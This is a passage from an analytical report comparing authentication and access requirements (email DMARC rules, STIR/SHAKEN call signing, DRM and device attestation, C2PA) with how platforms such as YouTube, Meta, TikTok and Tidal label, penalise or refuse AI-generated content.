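Kumaran reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% after the 2022 rule. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* gives Google's figures for the bulk sender rules: a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following recommended security practices. If the first two figures share a baseline, Gmail users still received about 140 billion unauthenticated messages that year, so the requirement fell far short of blocking all such mail, at least in its first year.

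Valimail, which sells DMARC services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, including more than half a million of the ten million most popular domains. The timing strongly suggests that the deadline caused much of the increase, though the count includes domains whose only new record was a DMARC policy of "none".

These figures measure compliance, and spammers can comply too. Cloudflare, which sells email filtering, reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC checks. The sample covers only Cloudflare's customers, and many of those passes were probably for domains the spammers owned. Still, the result suggests that a pass is weak evidence that a message is harmless.

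Evidence of reduced harm is harder to interpret. According to Wen, Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. He credits security features launched over the year, including a new language model that alone blocked 20% more spam. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the decline came from authentication.

Authentication probably helps mostly by making other filters more accurate. Once Gmail verifies that a message comes from museum.example, it can filter the message based on how recipients reacted to the museum's earlier mail. Google's limit on spam reports depends on authentication, because otherwise a spammer could send mail in the museum's name and ruin its record.

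### The providers' case and the complaint

Kumaran argues that badly configured bulk senders allow attackers to hide among them, and that users should be able to rely on a message's stated source without understanding authentication standards. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that it chose to refuse mail instead of sending it to the junk folder to remove confusion about why a message was there. This is a good argument for honest senders, who get an error they can act on, but refusal is worse for recipients, who can't find the message by searching their junk folder.

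Complaints soon followed. One commenter on Microsoft's announcement, who had used a forwarded personal address for over 20 years, bought event tickets but never received the seller's verification email and suspected that Outlook.com had refused it. The user could not confirm this, but it is plausible because forwarding breaks SPF. A business reported under the same post that Outlook.com had blocked its mail although SPF, DKIM and DMARC all showed a pass, and another commenter suggested that the domains did not align.

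In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders were unfamiliar with the Google and Yahoo requirements, although many of them may have sent too little mail for the bulk rules to apply.

Nobody seems to have measured how often Gmail or Outlook.com refuses legitimate mail from small or self-hosted servers. The size threshold exempts these servers from the strictest rules, but the company that supplies the connection usually controls the DNS entry for a server's internet address, so someone who runs a server at home may be unable to change it. Servers that share an internet address also share a reputation, so spam from one can harm delivery for the others. As Google's FAQ is worded, only bulk senders that meet every requirement qualify for help.

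Some of these difficulties predate the bulk sender rules. Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer who had run his own mail server for 23 years, gave up in 2022 because large providers kept losing or refusing his messages, even though he had set up the authentication records. His experience suggests that providers' judgements of reputation harm small servers more than the signing requirement does, though this is only one person's account. Google and Microsoft also sell email hosting, so they gain when people like Fenollosa stop running their own servers.

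### Telephone calls, where the law compelled signing

Scammers can fake the number that appears on a phone as easily as the From line of an email. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required the "speedy implementation" of a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required the largest phone companies to comply by mid-2021.

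The company that places a call on the network signs the calling number and attaches a grade, known as an attestation level. An A means the company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right. A C means it knows only where the call entered its network, as with a call from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to label or block the call.

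The call authentication system depends on a trust list, as Content Credentials do. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), 11 approved authorities issue certificates, and only to phone companies authorized under an industry body's policies. That body's report, STI-GA (2026), describes many companies losing or gaining authorization in 2025 after government action.

Despite the law, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, the highest share since the monthly series began in 2021, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026), which uses data from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus' software. Signatures travel only over internet-based networks, so a call that passes through older equipment loses its signature, as a photograph can lose its credential on a social network. TNS (2026), which analyses call traffic,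 found that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls over older networks to remove their own signatures.

TransNexus's robocall figures, which cover automated calls, show how much the grade is worth.

| Calls in August 2026 | Share that were robocalls |
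|---|---|
| All calls | 3.2% |
| Signed with an A | 1.6% |
| Signed with a B | 3.8% |
| Signed with a C | 7.8% |

An A grade halves the chance that a call is a robocall, while a C grade more than doubles it. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of those calls. An earlier figure that the FCC cites, also from TransNexus data, was 89.4% for the ten most prolific sources of robocalls. Phone companies grade their own customers and earn money from each call, so a careless or dishonest company has little reason to give a low grade. Even an A given honestly confirms only the number. As the FCC acknowledged in October 2025, the system often does not show people who is calling.

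In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter standards for the grades and a ban on accepting unsigned calls over internet-based networks. It also proposed that phone companies investigate the companies that send them traffic. The last proposal may matter most, because one participant's analysis, which the FCC cites, traced 80% of illegal calls to 25 carriers. If that is right, excluding a few dishonest signers would stop far more robocalls than refusing unsigned calls from everyone else.

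### The five questions for mail and calls

The table applies the five questions about any requirement to both systems.

| Question | Bulk mail to consumer accounts | American phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The recipient's mailbox provider, which may also sell email hosting | The recipient's phone company |
| What share complies? | Nobody publishes a share for all mail; unauthenticated mail to Gmail fell by 65% | 54.8% of calls arrive signed |
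| What does it cost? | A domain, and the technical work of setting up the records | Callers need nothing; phone companies need authorization and a certificate |
| What happens without it? | Delay, the spam folder or refusal, usually with an error code | The call can still connect, but the missing signature may count against it |
| Is there a way round? | Honest senders can use a large mail service; spammers register their own domains | Robocallers find a phone company that grants an A, or use older networks |

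American rules already bar phone companies from accepting calls from providers that have not filed a plan against robocalls in an FCC database, which held 10,872 filings in April 2026. A company may never block a call to 911 unless it knows without doubt that the call is unlawful.

### What carries over to media platforms

Email shows that a few large receivers can make an open standard compulsory without a law by starting with the largest senders and an easy requirement. A platform could do the same by first requiring credentials from advertisers or from accounts with very large audiences. Occasional posters would then face no new rule, just as a person who sends ten emails a day does not need DMARC.

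Gmail authenticates email mainly because it receives messages from servers it does not control and must work out who sent them. That reason does not apply to a social network, which already knows which account uploaded a photograph because the user logged in, and can judge that account by its earlier posts. Requiring a credential would instead show the platform how the photograph was made.

Email authentication does not check whether a message's content is deceptive. If a museum's newsletter contained an AI-generated picture of a painting the museum does not own, the message would still pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. So the fall in unauthenticated mail is evidence that senders comply when large receivers insist, but not that a signature requirement would reduce deceptive images.

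The museum can read the error code, correct its DNS entry and resend the newsletter an hour later, but a photographer cannot add a camera's signature to a photo after taking it.

Authentication lost in transit could be easier to restore for media than for mail, because a platform that strips credentials from its own copies can change its software. Gmail cannot stop a university or a mailing list from altering messages, and it exempts forwarded and list mail from the alignment rule. But once a picture has passed through several platforms and messaging apps, the last one must decide which of the earlier handlers to trust, a problem that ARC failed to solve for mail.

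## Copy protection and device attestation as conditions of access

Gmail's rules concern who sent a message, while copy protection and device attestation allow a film to play or a website to open only on an approved device or program. Content Credentials also depend on approved devices, so some critics say C2PA is a form of copy protection.

### One film, from streaming service to screen

Streaming services protect their films with digital rights management (DRM). They encrypt each film, and to play one, a browser needs a content decryption module, which is software that obtains the key and decrypts the video. Google's module, Widevine, works in Chrome, Firefox and most other browsers, and Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon Prime Video use it.

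Suppose a subscriber opens a film in Chrome on an Android phone. The file includes a short unencrypted block that identifies the keys the film needs. The service's web page passes this block to the decryption module through an interface that W3C, the web standards body, defines in *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026). The module then creates an encrypted request for a licence, which contains the keys and any conditions on their use.

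The page sends the request to the streaming service's server, which checks it, adds the service's own rules and forwards it to Widevine's licence service. According to Google, the licence works only on the device that requested it, and nobody can change its terms afterwards. The module uses the licence to decrypt the film, and the web page never holds a readable key.

Picture quality depends on the phone's Widevine security level. At the highest level, L1, the phone decrypts and processes video in a protected area of the processor. At L3, ordinary software does both, which makes the keys easier to steal, and *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022) reports that L3 devices get less than high definition. W3C recommends a separate key for each set of streams that has its own policy, so a service can send an L3 phone the key to the low-resolution version and withhold the others.

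Every level also requires the phone to start from a signed copy of its operating system, according to *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023). ASUS warns customers that unlocking a phone, the usual first step towards installing a different operating system, leaves it with L3 only. The owner is penalised with a worse picture for the same subscription price. Someone whose browser has no DRM module cannot watch protected video at all.

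### Who approves a player

W3C adopted Encrypted Media Extensions, the browser interface for playing copy-protected video, as an official standard in 2017. Anyone may implement it, and the standard requires browsers to support only a simple system called Clear Key. But the large streaming services require commercial DRM, so a browser needs a module from Google, Microsoft or Apple to play their films. Boing Boing's *How DRM has permitted Google to have an "open source" browser* (2019) objected that a free web standard had come to depend on a component that Google controls.

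Samuel Maddock spent two years building Metastream, an open-source browser that let friends in different places watch the same video in sync. Each person streamed the video separately, and Metastream shared only the playback position. In *I tried creating a web browser, and Google blocked me*, Maddock says he waited four months for a licence to use Widevine, Google's DRM system, before Google turned him down. He blames Google's refusal to allow DRM in an open-source project, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Firefox is also open source and has Widevine. TechCentral's *Rivals bristle over Chrome's browser dominance* (2019) also covered his request.

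Maddock then looked at the alternatives. Microsoft wanted $10,000 in advance, plus 35 cents for each copy of any software sold to users, and he found no open licensing from Apple. Maddock's *The End of Indie Web Browsers* also lists three projects that got no useful answer from Google. The makers of Brave, a much better-known browser, complained of long delays before they obtained the module. Even with a licence, a browser maker needs Google to sign a certificate for the program before releasing it.

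These accounts come from disappointed applicants, and nobody has published how many applications Google receives or refuses. Some small browsers do get approved, including Waterfox, which plays protected video. Floorp, another small browser, still cannot play Netflix or Spotify. Its developers have begun talking to Google but cannot promise approval or a date, because Widevine controls the process.

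Google can also withdraw approval. Axinom's *DRM Announcements* records that Widevine deactivated all earlier versions of its browser module on 20 January 2026, twelve weeks after the replacement reached the stable version of Chrome.

### The broadcast flag

Streaming services can require approved players because they control the decryption keys to their films, but American television stations could not do so because any receiver could decode their broadcasts. When the FCC consulted on copy protection for digital television in August 2002, film studios and broadcasters asked it to require receivers to enforce that protection.

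The broadcast flag was a digital code that a station could include in its signal without scrambling it. The rule that the FCC adopted in November 2003 required any device made from 1 July 2005 that could receive digital television to recognize the flag and prevent people from redistributing the programme, for example over the internet. Studios had argued that they would otherwise move their best programmes to pay television. The FCC agreed that it had to act, although it conceded that the threat was "not imminent".

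Two of the five commissioners, Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein, dissented in part. Both objected that stations could flag works already in the public domain. Copps also objected that stations could flag news and that the FCC had neglected privacy.

Nine library and consumer organisations sued. They first had to show that the rule would harm at least one of their members. They pointed to North Carolina State University, where a librarian was helping a professor put short clips of a Univision talk show online, behind a password, for students taking a Spanish course remotely. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful. The court found a substantial probability that the rule would prevent it, because a receiver that obeys the flag restricts copying regardless of its purpose.

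On 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply, the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). The court had to decide whether the rule fell within the FCC's "ancillary jurisdiction", its power to make rules that Congress has not specifically authorized. The subject of such a rule must fall within the FCC's general authority over communication by wire or radio, and the rule must reasonably support a duty that Congress has given the FCC.

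The flag failed the first condition because it had no effect until a broadcast was over, when the receiver was no longer taking part in any communication. Judge Harry Edwards wrote that the rules were "ancillary to nothing". He added that when Congress wanted the FCC to regulate receivers, it had passed specific laws, such as a 1962 act requiring television sets to pick up all channels. The court did not decide whether the flag also conflicted with copyright law.

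Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* described two ways to revive the idea. Congress could pass a law, or stations could scramble their signals, which existing sets could not unscramble. Neither happened, and the FCC deleted the rule, which had favoured studios, in 2011. Two years later, according to Courthouse News, the same court threw out FCC rules that favoured viewers by limiting how far satellite companies could restrict copying, again because the FCC had exceeded its ancillary power.

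The rulings restrict regulators, not legislatures. Congress itself has required device makers to enforce copy protection, through a 1998 law that makes analogue video recorders obey a copy-control signal. California's camera requirement is also a statute, so this objection does not apply to it. But an American agency that relied on general powers to make phones or televisions refuse unsigned video would probably lose in court, especially since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

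Receivers would have let people copy any programme without a flag, so the rule would have affected only programmes that a station had chosen to mark. Requiring credentials for distribution, by contrast, restricts anything without them, including everything made before they existed.

### Web Environment Integrity

In spring 2023 four Google engineers proposed attestation for the web in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023). They wanted websites to be able to tell, for example, whether people or automated programs were viewing their advertisements.

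Under the proposal, a web page would ask an "attester", normally the company behind the visitor's operating system, for a statement about the device. The attester would sign a short token giving its own name and its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. The token would be tied to one request, so nobody could reuse it for another. The page would pass the token to the website's server, which would check the signature and decide what to do. The engineers ruled out including a unique device number, but they left open whether the token should name the browser.

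The Web Environment Integrity explainer aimed to keep browsers without attestation working, but acknowledged that websites might refuse them anyway. It suggested a "holdback" as a safeguard. For a small percentage of device and website combinations, the system would behave as if the device could not supply an attestation token. A website that turned away everyone without a token would then lose some genuine visitors, which would discourage the practice. The explainer noted that a holdback would not suit uses that need an answer every time.

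The proposal met strong opposition. EFF's *WEI?* predicted that some websites would block anyone without an "approved" operating system and browser. A former member of the Chrome team pointed out in *Speaking as a recent former Chromie who wants you to succeed* that an attacker can cheaply hire people with genuine devices. The former team member also thought a holdback would cancel the small security benefit without reliably preventing lockouts.

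By September 2023 the proposal's defenders had conceded much of this. According to the minutes of a W3C session (2023), one of them said that the holdback had not gone far enough, and that neither browsers nor users had any incentive to keep it. On 2 November Google dropped the proposal and promised to remove its code from Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) describes the much narrower experiment that replaced it, which would let companies check the app and the device when their video or audio plays inside other people's Android apps.

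Many genuine photographs lose their Content Credentials before they reach a platform, which acts as an unintended holdback by giving the platform less reason to refuse unsigned uploads. Each platform that starts preserving credentials makes them more useful as labels, but also weakens this protection for unsigned uploads.

### Attestation in apps and on websites today

Attestation was already common in apps. Google's Play Integrity service lets developers check whether their app is genuine and running on a certified Android device. It replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Apple offers a similar service called App Attest.

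Each developer decides how to respond to a device's attestation result. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Play Integrity Is Locking Privacy-Focused Android Users Out of Cars*, describes users of GrapheneOS and LineageOS who cannot use Volkswagen's car app, some banking apps and government identity apps. The article relies largely on users' reports, so it is weak evidence of how common such refusals are.

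Attestation has also returned to the web through Google's reCAPTCHA, which many websites use to tell people from bots. In May 2026, Holwerda's *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services* drew attention to a support page that lists a recent version of Google Play Services as a requirement for verification on an Android phone. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, writes that this matters little to most Android owners but is a big problem for people who have removed Google's software. EFF's Cory Doctorow, in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (2026), considers it a repeat of the 2023 proposal and argues that it will let companies block independent versions of Android.

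A website can block new software without using attestation. Cloudflare's Turnstile, another widely used check for bots, blocked the new browser Ladybird (2026) until May 2026.

Apple introduced its version of device attestation, Private Access Tokens, in 2022, and it protects privacy better. An approved device receives a limited batch of single-use tokens, and websites cannot use them to link one visit to another. Mozilla (2026), which makes Firefox, objects that the tokens still require the manufacturer to control the device. If most websites required them, people would need expensive hardware from a few companies to use the web.

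Mozilla argues that websites mostly need to limit how much any one visitor can do, and do not need to know what software the visitor runs. Anything hard to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription or an established account, can support such a limit. Under its proposal, PACT, a company that already has such a relationship with a person would give the person's browser tokens. The browser would exchange a token for a credential containing a hidden counter, and a website would learn only whether the visitor was still under its limit. People without tokens would get a puzzle or a login page, as they do now.

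PACT is still a sketch, and Mozilla admits that websites might settle on a few token issuers, who would become gatekeepers themselves. PACT also could not show how a photograph was made. But a platform mainly worried about a flood of generated images could limit each account's uploads without considering the type of camera used.

The law can also forbid companies from requiring approved equipment. For decades, Americans could connect a telephone or other device to the network only if the telephone company supplied it. The FCC ended this in its 1968 Carterfone decision, which allowed any device that did not harm the network, as Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* recounts. Answering machines, fax machines and modems followed.

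### The ban on breaking locks, and bans on removing records

Digital rights management (DRM) would be much weaker without legal backing. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and making or distributing tools to do so.

American courts disagree about whether the ban on bypassing copy protection applies when the person does not intend to infringe copyright. One federal appeals court required some connection with infringement in 2004, and another rejected that requirement in 2010. Every three years the Library of Congress grants exemptions, which have covered good-faith security research and the use of film clips in teaching. The exemptions allow people to bypass a lock but generally do not allow anyone to supply them with a tool for doing so, so an exemption may be of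 little use to a teacher who cannot write the tool.

*The Quest for Netflix on Asahi Linux* describes how Spotify's web player would not play after the writer installed a version of Linux that had no Widevine module. The writer only wanted to listen to a service they already used, but found it challenging to get it working without breaching the DMCA. Boing Boing reports that researchers who reveal flaws in DRM systems risk civil and criminal penalties, and that W3C declined to include protection for them in its standard.

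Section 1202 of the same law protects information about a work, such as the author's name and the terms of use, rather than the copy protection on it. Removing this information without permission is unlawful if the person who does so knows, or has reason to know, that it will help or hide infringement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software for property listings stripped the metadata from their pictures. They lost because they could not show that the company knew this would lead to infringement. A social network that discards credentials when it shrinks pictures is in much the same position, but California's coming ban on platforms stripping provenance data does not depend on copyright.

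Breaking copy protection gives someone access that the owner has refused, whereas removing a provenance record only deprives later viewers of information. A ban on removing records therefore interferes much less with lawful uses than a ban on breaking copy protection, since people can still copy, quote or parody the picture. It does burden people who have good reason to delete something in the record, such as a location.

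Section 1201 would probably not apply to someone who uses a forged credential to get past an upload gate, because the gate controls access to an audience, not to a copyrighted work. It could apply to someone who extracts a signing key from a camera, because the camera's software is itself copyrighted and may be protected by a digital lock.

### Whether C2PA is DRM under another name

yumechi.jp's *A Critical Look at C2PA* makes the case that it is. A credential can prove that a particular program made a picture only if the program holds a secret that nobody else can use. If the owner of the computer could read the secret, the owner could sign false statements with it. The program's maker therefore has to hide the key from the owner, just as DRM hides the key to a film. Anyone can inspect and alter open-source software, so a cautious authority would never vouch for drawing programs such as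 Krita and GIMP.

The first steps of this argument are right. C2PA's evaluation requires products to protect their signing keys, and DRM licences impose similar duties, called robustness rules. "Never" is too strong, since a project can get its official version approved. But that approval does not help people who modify the program, and the freedom to modify it is the point of open source.

The comparison fails on what happens to the file.

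| | DRM for streamed video | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Whose equipment needs approval | The viewer's | The maker's |
| What the secret key does | Unlocks the film | Signs the record |
| What an unapproved program can do | It cannot play the film | It can open, copy and edit the file, and check the record |
| What follows if someone defeats or removes it | The film can be copied freely | The file still opens, without its history |
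| How approval ends | The DRM company deactivates a module or revokes a device | An authority revokes a certificate, or C2PA removes a product from its list |

The C2PA format does not stop a file from opening. Checking a signature requires only public keys, so the maker of a new browser can display and verify a signed photograph without asking anyone, whereas Maddock needed Google's permission to play a film. C2PA has no licence server, and a picture's maker cannot use its credential to control who sees it.

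The C2PA format cannot deny access on its own, but a platform could do so by refusing unsigned uploads. This would resemble device attestation more than DRM. As in Web Environment Integrity, a company's server would require signed proof that an approved product had been used, and would deny service without it. This would restrict people who want to publish, while viewers could still open any file that reached them. A browser or phone that blocked unsigned files would be much closer to DRM, but the C2PA standard does not call for this.

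yumechi.jp also predicts that people in economic hardship will lack this "golden seal" of trust, and that social media will devalue their work as a result. Whether that happens depends on the platforms, so C2PA cannot answer the objection by pointing out that its files open for everyone.

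## What platforms do with credentials and AI marks today

Large platforms mostly use credentials to find AI-generated content, and rarely to confirm that a picture came from a camera. None refuses ordinary uploads for lacking a credential, because nearly everything people post lacks one. But several have begun to withhold money or recommendations from work they identify as AI-made, and a few music services refuse it altogether.

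### YouTube

YouTube uses credentials for both purposes. It requires creators to disclose realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered, such as a fictional tornado approaching a real city, or AI music that is the main focus of a video. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* exempts beauty filters, colour correction, captions and obvious fantasy. Creators answer yes or no when they upload, and YouTube adds a label for viewers if they answer yes.

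Since May 2026, YouTube has also added the label itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use and the creator has not answered the disclosure question. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, creators can usually reverse a mistaken label, but not if the file's C2PA metadata shows that AI generated the whole video. The help page applies this exception to any content with C2PA metadata. The narrower exception makes more sense, because YouTube also uses C2PA metadata to recognize camera footage.

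YouTube can show the notice "Captured with a camera" in a video's expanded description only if the recording tool supports version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard and nobody has edited the sound or picture. A clip can become ineligible if it passes through a photo album that doesn't support the standard, and a news report made entirely of genuine shots would be ineligible if an editor added narration. Below the notice, YouTube often names the authority that signed the credential.

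YouTube tells viewers that a missing camera notice does not mean somebody altered the video. It also warns that someone could film a screen showing a synthetic image, and that camera makers may differ in how well they detect this.

YouTube says that an AI label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or earnings. But creators who consistently fail to disclose AI use risk having videos removed or losing their place in the Partner Programme, through which YouTube shares revenue.

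### Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X

Meta adds an "AI info" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it finds an industry-standard AI mark or the uploader discloses AI use, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. The label originally read "Made with AI", but Meta softened the wording after a backlash from photographers. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* argues that the label still appears on lightly edited real photographs while deliberate fakes go unlabeled.

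Labeling AI video is harder for Meta because its usual label depends on uploaders honestly disclosing AI use or on a referral to the company's policy staff. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considers this inadequate given the amount of AI video. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, it also expresses concern about reports that Meta applies C2PA inconsistently, even to the output of its own AI tools.

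TikTok announced in May 2024 that it was the first video platform to read Content Credentials and label AI content automatically, according to Make Influence, a marketing site. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion videos as AI-made by July 2026. That total combines credentials, watermarks and creators' own labels, so it doesn't show how many credentials TikTok found.

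LinkedIn shows its "cr" pin but drops the credential itself. X's rule on AI war footage relies partly on metadata that posters can strip.

In 2025 the *Washington Post* tested whether platforms honour credentials by posting one AI-generated video on eight of them. The AI Incident Database reproduces part of the article. According to PodcastVideos' *Platform Transparency Falters*, only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, in a place where few viewers would look, and most of the others stripped or ignored the credentials. The test was small, but larger audits found similar gaps.

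### Google Search and advertising

Google said in September 2024 that its "About this image" panel in Search, which users have to open, would show whether a picture's credential recorded AI tools. It also said that its advertising systems had begun to read C2PA metadata, and that it hoped to use the information to enforce its policies. A credential could therefore influence whether Google approves an advertisement, but this would not require advertisers to supply one.

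Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* reports that Meta has used C2PA since June 2026 to detect advertisements made with other companies' AI tools, and that Google introduced "How this ad was made" in July for advertisements on Search, YouTube and its Discover feed. Advertisers who use real footage need no AI label. Billo also reports that AI labels reduce engagement, especially with emotional content. The company sells videos by human creators, so it has a reason to emphasize this.

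Meta has a stricter rule for political advertisements. From January 2024 it required advertisers to disclose realistic images, video or sound that they had created or altered digitally, and said it would reject advertisements that lacked the disclosure. Advertisers disclose by ticking a box, so the rule doesn't depend on credentials.

### How often AI labels appear

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with 55%, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool.

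In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC compared the results with the marks each AI company uses. OpenAI and Google record AI use inside a credential, while Meta writes it in the Digital Source Type field, an unsigned entry in a picture's ordinary metadata.

| Platform | Reads C2PA credentials | Reads the unsigned field | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
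|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | No | 67% |
| Pinterest | OpenAI's, but not Google's | Yes | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes | No | About 50% |
| TikTok | Yes | No | About a third |
| Instagram | No | Yes | 14% (15 of 105) |

Many of the failures therefore come from mismatched formats, which companies could fix. OpenAI and Google even use different versions of the C2PA standard. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of mark. Labelling worked well where the formats matched. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, for example, labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools.

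One journalist ran the March audit with a fairly small sample, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely. But the test was easy for the platforms, because the journalist used well-known AI tools and did not remove the marks before uploading, as someone trying to deceive might.

The audits also measure only what viewers see. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. On such a platform, a credential could already affect moderation or ranking without showing up in a count of labels.

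### Labels, penalties and gates in force

The table groups the main rules by what happens to the content. The LinkedIn and Snapchat penalties come from a secondary source, Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. The music services' rules come from Giella's *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (2026).

| Type | Where | What triggers it | Consequence |
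|---|---|---|---|
| Label | YouTube | Disclosure, a credential or YouTube's own detection | AI label |
| Label | YouTube | Signed camera footage with no edits | "Captured with a camera" |
| Label | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Disclosure or an industry-standard mark | "AI info" |
| Label | TikTok | Disclosure, a credential or a watermark | AI label |
| Label | LinkedIn | A credential | "cr" pin |
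| Penalty | YouTube | Music made entirely by AI | No share of subscription revenue |
| Penalty | YouTube | Repetitive or mass-produced videos | No revenue from the Partner Programme |
| Penalty | LinkedIn | Detection of low-quality AI posts | Fewer recommendations |
| Penalty | Snapchat | Videos made entirely by AI | No recommendation in Spotlight, its public video feed |
| Penalty | X | Undisclosed AI video of armed conflict | No advertising revenue for 90 days |
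| Penalty | Deezer, Qobuz | AI-generated music | No recommendation |
| Gate | YouTube | Consistent failure to disclose AI use | Possible removal |
| Gate | Meta | Political advertisement without the required disclosure | Rejection |
| Gate | Tidal, Bandcamp | AI-generated music | Refusal |

YouTube and Meta can refuse content that lacks a disclosure, so disclosure is strictly a condition of distribution there, though uploaders can meet it by declaring AI use. Tidal and Bandcamp refuse work because AI made it. No rule in the table bars content because the uploader cannot prove that it came from a camera or a person.

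### Music services go beyond labels

Tidal is the clearest example of a platform moving from labeling and penalizing AI music to refusing it. It used to accept AI-generated music but label it and exclude it from royalties. On 24 November 2026 it announced that from 9 December it would reject and remove tracks made entirely by AI and forbid distributors to deliver them. Musicians may still use AI as an aid. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal's music business, said that tagging and demonetizing had not been enough.

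Tidal classed 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days as wholly AI-generated, with a one-day high of more than 60%. It expects to delete 29 million songs. According to Andersen, 96% of AI-generated songs on the service have never been played, so Tidal will lose few listeners by deleting them. A wrongful refusal by its detector is much more serious for the musician, who loses access to the service.

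Because so many tracks are AI-made, credentials could also become significant much sooner in music than in photography. If Tidal's 43% is right and no AI track has an accepted credential, then by the formula for unsigned uploads, a track without a credential is more likely than not AI-made once a quarter of human-made tracks have one, compared with about 95% in the earlier photograph example. Human musicians would then be under pressure to sign their recordings even if no service required it.

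Diab (2026), who runs YouTube's recorded music business, announced on 4 December in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that YouTube was excluding fully AI tracks from subscription payouts. These tracks can still earn advertising revenue, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song can still earn both kinds of income. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*, reports that music executives had lobbied for the change for months and had pressed Spotify to do the same. Diab described a flood of low-effort tracks but said the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far.

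Spotify labels AI music and has removed more than 50 million spam and low-quality tracks from its recommendations. It has removed another 75 million AI tracks from the service, according to Giella. Apple Music relies on disclosure instead of detection.

These measures respond mainly to the volume of AI content and competition for revenue, not to deception. Shops also struggle with volume. AI-made submissions have slowed review at Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and led it to cancel a promotional event, according to *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026). A shop with too many submissions to review could want a credential requirement simply to shorten the queue.

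### Penalties that reach human creators

YouTube bars videos it considers "inauthentic content" from earning money. It introduced the term in July 2025 for repetitive and mass-produced videos, which it had already excluded under another name. In July 2026 it clarified that the category covers repetitive AI-generated videos and AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics (TechRepublic, *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, 2026). YouTube does not exclude videos merely because they are AI-generated.

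Earlier in 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views under this policy. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from people who make their own videos without appearing on camera that the campaign penalised them too. Kotzer cites an earlier case in which YouTube apologised to a patient with the paralysing disease ALS, who speaks with an AI voice, and let the patient earn money again.

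Labels can also be wrong. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) describes creators who use no AI but have had their work labelled as AI-made by platforms. Some compare the label to a "scarlet letter". No platform has published how often it makes this mistake.

A camera credential could help such creators contest a mistake, giving them a reason to sign even where nobody requires it. It would not help the patient with the AI voice, because a credential that accurately recorded the voice would confirm the detector's finding.

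### The reward for removing a mark

Uploaders have a reason to remove an AI mark once it reduces their income. Constantin reports that YouTube identifies fully AI tracks through its own technology, disclosures and watermarks. YouTube's general promise that disclosure won't affect earnings no longer holds for these tracks, because disclosing one on the upload form can cost the uploader subscription income.

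Suppose a fully AI track would earn S in subscription revenue. The uploader hides its origin, YouTube catches it with probability d, and the uploader then loses K in addition to the subscription revenue. Hiding is worthwhile whenever

(1 − d) × S > d × K

YouTube threatens penalties for consistently failing to disclose, so K may be close to zero for a first offence. Hiding then brings a net gain on average even if YouTube catches nine tracks in ten. To deter hiding, K would have to exceed one-ninth of S at that detection rate, or S if YouTube caught only half.

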